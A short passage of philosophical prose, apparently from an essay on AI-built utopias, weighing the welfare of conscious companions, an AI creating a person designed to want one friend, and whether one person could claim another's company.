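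If the companions were conscious, we would have to consider their welfare too. Roko worries that most people would want a utopia full of other humans with themselves at the top, and that the others might consent to lives that were far from the best for them. An AI could create someone like Ben whose greatest wish was to be Ann's friend. Ann would then have a real friend, but the AI would have given him little chance to want anything else.

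Even if Ann turned down every substitute, Ben might accept one. He could move to a universe of his own and be so happy with the companions there that he never thought of her again. Ann would have what she wanted for him but would have lost the friendship. Neither proposal gives her any claim to his company, and it is hard to see how a proposal could do so without making Ben live in her world against his wishes.
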